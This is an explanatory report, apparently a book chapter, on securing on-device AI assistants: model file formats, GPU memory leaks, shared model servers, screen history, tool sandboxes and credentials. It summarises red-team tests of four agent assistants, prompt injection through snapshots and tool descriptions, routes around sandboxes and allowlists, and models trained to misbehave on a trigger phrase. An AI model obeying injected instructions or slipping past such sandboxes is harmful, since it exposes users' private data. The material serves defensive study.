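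Data-only formats avoid this. SafeTensors, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights, so a loader needs very few operations to read it. GGUF followed in 2023 and is common for running language models on personal computers. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found files in the older pickle format in about 45 percent of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

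Scanners look for pickle files that call functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two harmful test models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. This is safer, but 15.4 percent of the pickle-only repositories Kellas and colleagues sampled contained a model that the restricted loader couldn't load, and some libraries turn it off so that their own models work.

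PickleBall analyses each library's source code to find which functions legitimate models need, then blocks all others when that library loads a model. It loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones, while increasing loading time by about 2.6 percent. An attacker could still try to combine permitted functions into something harmful.

An operating-system maker can simply use a data-only format for its own models. The problem returns when an app or the user supplies one.

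Even a data-only file needs a parser, and a parser may mishandle memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran a GGUF parser more than 12 million times in 24 hours on automatically altered files. The parser never crashed or loaded a malformed file. This is encouraging, but a day of testing covers only a small part of the files an attacker could write.

An easy extra precaution is to parse the model file in a separate process that can read only that file and has no network access. An attacker who took over the parser would then gain little beyond the file they supplied. Inference does not need network access either, because the harness can exchange text with it locally.

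A signature lets the device check that a model came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the model is harmless. Someone may have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and a safe format or a sandboxed parser wouldn't detect that. Only limits on what the model's output can cause would help.

### Graphics and neural processors

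A process sandbox restricts a program's requests to the kernel, but inference mostly runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processor, a chip designed for this kind of calculation. Programs reach these chips through a driver, which translates their requests into hardware commands. The sandbox can allow or deny use of the driver, but once it allows access, the driver and the chip determine how well one program's data is separated from another's.

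Even a process sandbox that works perfectly may not stop one program from reading data that another left in the GPU. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, which it called LeftoverLocals, in some processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU has a small, fast memory for intermediate results, and these processors did not clear it between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left. The researchers used a separate program to reconstruct a chatbot's answers this way. On one AMD card, a single query to a fairly small language model leaked around 180 megabytes.

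Apple corrected the fault in its M3 and A17 processors, but a laptop with the older M2 was still affected when the researchers retested it shortly before publication. Qualcomm patched the firmware of some devices, and Imagination corrected its driver software. AMD announced an optional mode that prevents programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the memory between them. It planned to leave this mode off by default, so users who didn't know about it could remain unprotected.

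Drivers are also hard for outsiders to check. *gKSM* (2026), a proposal for saving GPU memory, explains that model weights and caches ultimately go through NVIDIA's CUDA driver, only part of which is open source. It would let several inference programs share identical pages of memory, so the system must stop one program from changing a page that another still uses. Operating systems do this for ordinary memory by copying a shared page when a program writes to it, but NVIDIA's driver doesn't offer that for shared GPU memory.

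A system could reduce the risk by clearing GPU memory between programs, or by letting only one trusted service run models on the GPU. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes tracking information flow on the GPU to keep users' data apart. Neural processors need the same separation, but there seem to be no public tests of them comparable to the LeftoverLocals tests.

### One model service for many apps

A language model takes up too much memory for every app to load its own copy. On Android, a system service called AICore therefore runs Google's Gemini Nano model for many apps. Apple's Foundation Models framework also gives apps access to a shared model. According to Google's documentation, as summarised in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), AICore isolates each request and doesn't retain it.

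Tests of similar software show how such a service could expose users' text. Ibrahim and colleagues examined local model servers that people install themselves, including the widely used llama.cpp. After each answer, they found 13 or 14 readable copies of the user's prompt in the server's memory. They then had twelve clients use one server in turn and recovered text from eleven of them.

Ordinary processing creates these copies because the software converts a request between forms several times and doesn't immediately overwrite the memory it releases. When the researchers made the server clear some of this memory, the number of copies fell from 110 to 78 and the recovered text from 10.8 to 3.35 megabytes, but they could still recover something from eleven of the twelve clients. Clearing the model's cache, one of the largest structures, changed response times by less than 0.6 percent, so the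 difficulty is in finding all the copies rather than in the time it takes to erase them.

Reading these copies requires access to the server's memory, which another program in the same user account may have. Running the server as a system service with its own account prevents ordinary apps from reading that memory. The service could also start a new process for each app and end it afterwards. The kernel clears memory before giving it to another process, so the next app's process would not receive the copies.

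A separate account wouldn't fix the other fault that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The llama.cpp server can save the state of a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In all 200 trials, one client could restore another client's conversation. The server evidently checked whether the client could use the service, but not whether the conversation belonged to that client. This is a confused deputy problem, since the server has legitimate access to every saved conversation and used it for a client that lacked it. A system service can avoid this by attaching the app's identity to each saved state, because the operating system knows which app is calling.

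Timing can reveal text as well. If a new prompt begins the same way as one the server has recently processed, the server can reuse cached work and respond sooner. A client can guess how someone else's prompt began and measure the delay to check the guess. In the tests, the delays distinguished correct guesses from wrong ones perfectly, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. A separate cache for each app would prevent this leak between apps. The service could still share a cache of its own fixed instructions, which contain nothing private.

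A system service should also accept requests only from apps on the device. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that anyone on the internet could reach 32,723 servers running Ollama, another program for running models locally.

### Search indexes and screen history

An assistant needs an index of the user's documents to find "the invoice from the plumber". Many indexes use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Embeddings look meaningless to a person, but they can reveal what the passage was about. Chung and Badhe therefore treat embeddings, summaries and inferred facts as private data in their own right.

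Recall, a Windows feature, regularly saves snapshots of the screen so that the user can search for anything she has seen. In the version Microsoft announced in May 2024, malware running in the user's account could read the resulting database. Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the feature. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on. Windows encrypts the snapshots and the search index, and a security chip protects the keys. Windows decrypts the data in an enclave, a region of memory that the hypervisor shields even from the Windows kernel. The user must confirm her identity before searching.

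This protects the store well against a stolen laptop or malware that copies files. But search results have to leave the enclave to appear on the screen, so malware in the user's session could presumably capture them after she confirms her identity. The enclave also doesn't protect against an assistant that has permission to search Recall and follows hidden instructions to look for passwords.

Screen history can carry prompt injection. If the user visits a malicious page, the snapshot includes its text, and an assistant may retrieve that text weeks later while working on something else. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the store returns exactly what it saved. To guard against it, the system would have to save the text's origin along with the text, as with Apple's timer label.

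Deletion is difficult because one snapshot can lead to several further records, such as the recognised text, an embedding and a summary. Chung and Badhe propose planting test items and checking every store after the user deletes them:

deletion score = item–store pairs that are gone / item–store pairs tested

For example, suppose a tester plants ten notes and checks four stores for each, which makes 40 pairs. If three embeddings remain, the score is 37/40, or 92.5 percent, but the assistant may still be able to find traces of three of the ten notes. The score is therefore useful only with a list of what remained.

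### Why local processing does not settle privacy

Companies often present processing on the device as a guarantee of privacy. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, argue that it determines only where the calculation happens. They distinguish six ways in which an assistant can still violate the user's privacy, even if it never contacts a server for inference:

- **Access expansion:** the assistant uses sources outside the task, such as medical letters when the user asked about invoices.
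- **Context collapse:** information from one part of the user's life affects another, as when private mail shapes a message to an employer.
- **Inference amplification:** the assistant works out a sensitive fact that no single document states.
- **Persistence:** data or conclusions remain available after the task.
- **Actionable disclosure:** information that doesn't belong to the task influences an action, such as a message.
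- **Governance drift:** an update changes what the assistant may read, keep or send after someone has reviewed it.

An auditor first defines a single feature and lists its data sources, stores, tools and connections. This stops a company from citing one safe component as evidence that a whole assistant is safe. The auditor then rates five kinds of control from 0 to 3. Level 1 means a broad control, level 2 a control designed for the feature, and level 3 an enforced control with evidence from tests. If the evidence doesn't settle an important point, the rating is "undetermined".

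Chung and Badhe applied this method to the published documentation of four features:

| Feature | Limits on data | Limits on combining and inferring | Retention | Tools and outside connections | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models, 2025 text-only version | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, single request | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
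| Android AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The documentation describes broad limits, such as which account may access Recall, but not how a feature is limited to the data a task needs. Features with very different practices can also get the same rating. Private Cloud Compute gets a 2 for retention because Apple specifies that it doesn't keep requests, while Recall gets a 2 because Microsoft documents what it keeps and for how long.

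Chung and Badhe ran no tests, so these ratings aren't evidence that any of the products leaks data. Two people rated the features separately and agreed on 19 of 20 points, but they worked for the same company, and 12 of those points were in categories where every feature received the same rating. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the ratings. In the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, another client of the server could restore a user's conversation even though inference ran on her own machine.

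### Four assistants tested as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues took a more practical approach in May 2026. They compared the parts of an assistant with those of an operating system and attacked four assistants at the points where the comparison suggested a protection should exist.

In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel, tools are system calls, skills are programs, and the model's input is working memory. An assistant should therefore remain secure whatever its model outputs, just as an operating system should remain secure whatever a user types. A kernel also keeps one program from reading another's memory, but all four assistants lack this separation because they put the results of different tools into the same model input.

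The researchers tested OpenClaw and three related assistants. IronClaw is a rewrite that emphasises security, Nanobot has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's container for OpenClaw. Each assistant ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every attack. A monitor in the kernel recorded which files and network addresses the assistant reached, so the result didn't depend on what the assistant reported. The attacker could send the assistant messages or supply a skill, but had no direct access to the computer.

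The table shows how many of the 16 attacks succeeded within three attempts. Some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw or Nanobot because those assistants lack the relevant features.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
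| Sandbox around the host system | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web addresses | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked best and separation inside the assistant worked worst. NemoClaw's container did not improve that separation because it held all the users, skills and memory together. In all four assistants, one person could get a secret that another had told the assistant just by asking for it. A family sharing a device would have the same problem. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session store, and each tool call only the data it needs.

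The researchers attribute IronClaw's result to its emphasis on security and its smaller set of features. But Nanobot did at least as well, even though more of the attacks applied to it. The researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, so many of its users have less protection than the table suggests.

The choice of model also mattered more for OpenClaw than for IronClaw. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5, the model in the main tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same attacks succeeded against OpenClaw only 5 times out of 16, mostly because the new model refused. They didn't adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so adapted attacks may succeed more often. Successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. Pirch and colleagues are right that an assistant shouldn't rely on refusals, but the model can evidently make up for some of the assistant's missing protections,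 at least against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

### Tool servers and the way around a sandbox

IronClaw runs some of its tools in a runtime for WebAssembly, a program format originally designed for browsers. A WebAssembly program can open files and network connections only through functions that the runtime provides. IronClaw's runtime gives tools access only to the assistant's workspace and to approved web addresses.

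This sandbox applies only to tools that the assistant calls directly. Tools called through an MCP server run outside the WebAssembly runtime, so its limits don't apply to them. In the tests, the researchers got IronClaw to fetch an arbitrary address despite its list of approved ones, presumably through a similar gap in what the list covers.

Developers can't easily move every MCP server into WebAssembly, because many servers use local programs or databases. *IronCurtain*, a research prototype by the security engineer Niels Provos, instead puts each server in its own operating-system sandbox with as few permissions as possible. A trusted process between the agent and the servers checks every request. The agent can run in a container that connects only to this process and a proxy for contacting its model.

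The user writes rules in plain English, and IronCurtain translates them into fixed rules before the agent starts. For example, "ask me before pushing to any remote" becomes a rule that pauses certain commands in Git, a program for managing versions of code. The translation can be wrong, so the user has to read the result. IronCurtain shows that such a design can run, but Provos has reported no tests of how well it resists attacks.

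The harness also needs to ensure that a tool's name runs the right program. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill could replace a helper program, or change where the system looks for it, so that the harness runs the attacker's program under a trusted name. NemoClaw doesn't prevent this. The harness should keep its list of tools where the agent can't change it and verify each program before running it.

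A malicious server can include instructions in its tool descriptions or results even when it is sandboxed, and the harness puts both into the model's input. The assistant therefore has to treat both as untrusted.

### Credentials

Code that an assistant runs doesn't need access to the user's passwords or login tokens. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, attempts to read secrets from environment variables and the user's home folder succeeded only against OpenClaw, the one assistant without an active sandbox.

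IronCurtain keeps the key for its model service out of the agent's container. The container holds a fake key in the right format, and the proxy outside replaces it with the real one when the agent contacts the model. An attacker who takes over the container can steal only the fake key, which is useless elsewhere.

But the attacker can still use the real key through the proxy while the session lasts. Replacing a mail password this way would stop the attacker from stealing it, though the agent could still send out the user's private letters. The proxy therefore has to check what each request does and which account it is for. Anthropic learned this when Cowork's network filter let files out through an approved address.

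Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce the damage further. For the invoices, the assistant could receive one token for reading messages from suppliers and another for sending a single message to the accountant. Mail services usually offer broader permissions, such as sending any message as the user, so the operating system's proxy would have to enforce these narrower limits.

### Two proposals for a new system layer

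Two research groups want to combine these protections in one layer of the operating system. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would remove the usual system calls from the agent's environment, so the agent couldn't open an arbitrary file, start a program or create a network connection. It could use only specific functions, such as reading a declared document or sending a message.

Before the agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the documents, tools, web addresses and recipients it needs. A component called Weaver then builds an environment containing only the functions the manifest covers. Another component checks each request against the manifest, and a gateway outside the environment holds the credentials and carries out approved requests. In the invoice example, the manifest could name the accountant as the only recipient, so the environment would offer no way to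 write to a stranger.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that permitted functions can still leak data when combined. An agent could fetch confidential data, summarise it and include the summary in a permitted message. They propose labelling data by origin and requiring approval for risky combinations. They also note that no program can reliably determine whether arbitrary code matches its declared purpose, and that existing software would need changes to run in this environment.

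*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is less radical and would sit on top of an ordinary kernel. Like Aura, which some of the same researchers designed, it relies on signed identities and labels for untrusted data. All access to models, tools and storage would go through three interfaces. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel would work out which files and addresses the tool needs and have the Linux kernel block everything else, both for the tool and for any programs it starts.

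AgentKernel would label individual memories instead of whole sessions. Suppose a session contains a user's preference, a private email and a web page. A single label would have to mark everything as both secret and untrusted, which would make the harmless preference hard to use. AgentKernel would work out which text supports each memory and label that memory accordingly. Zou and colleagues admit that an attacker could write text that confuses this step, so that a memory is labeled as more trustworthy than it should be.

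Their rule for combining permissions has another problem. If several skills work together, the workflow gets only the permissions they all share:

*S*_workflow = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

This prevents one skill from borrowing another's authority. But take a skill that may read mail and another that may look up contacts and send messages:

{read mail} ∩ {read contacts, send messages} = ∅

Taken literally, the rule would leave a workflow for the invoice task with no permissions. Each skill would need to keep its own permissions while the system controls the data that passes between skills, as in IsolateGPT.

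AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture with no implementation or measurements. Zou and colleagues say AgentKernel's enforcement is impossible to bypass, but they haven't yet published measurements of its security or speed, and they have postponed formal proofs. Their claim also assumes that the agent has no other route to its tools, and in practice sandboxes often leave one open.

The study of the four assistants suggests one way this could happen. Pirch and colleagues monitored their agents with the same Linux kernel feature that AgentKernel would use to restrict them. They had to monitor containers separately, because a background service starts a container's programs, so those programs don't count as started by the agent. A limit that covers only a tool and the programs it starts would also miss those programs.

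AgentKernel also relies partly on language models to decide what to let through, and its kernel restrictions depend on Linux. A version for Windows or macOS would need an equivalent mechanism.

### Protection for each component

| Component | Existing protection | Gap | Needed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Data-only formats, scanners, restricted loaders | Many shared models still use pickle, and a safe format can hold a harmful model | Data-only files with signatures, and a parser process without network access |
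| Inference software | Process sandbox, memory checks during testing | Copies of prompts remain in memory | Own account without network access, and a fresh process for each app |
| Graphics and neural processors | Separation by the driver and chip | A process sandbox can't enforce it, and outsiders can check only part of the driver | Clearing memory between programs, or one trusted service that runs all models |
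| Shared model service | System account, isolation of requests | Saved conversations and caches can reveal one app's data to another | State and caches tied to the calling app's identity |
| Indexes and screen history | Encryption, enclave, identity check before a search | A misled assistant can search them, and derived records may survive deletion | Access for each task, labels for origin, deletion from every store |
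| MCP servers and skills | WebAssembly or container for some tools | Calls can take another route, and the servers' text can mislead the model | A sandbox for each server, one compulsory checkpoint and a protected list of tools |
| Credentials | Password stores, proxies that hold the real key | The agent can misuse an account without seeing its password | Short-lived credentials for one task, with a check on each request |
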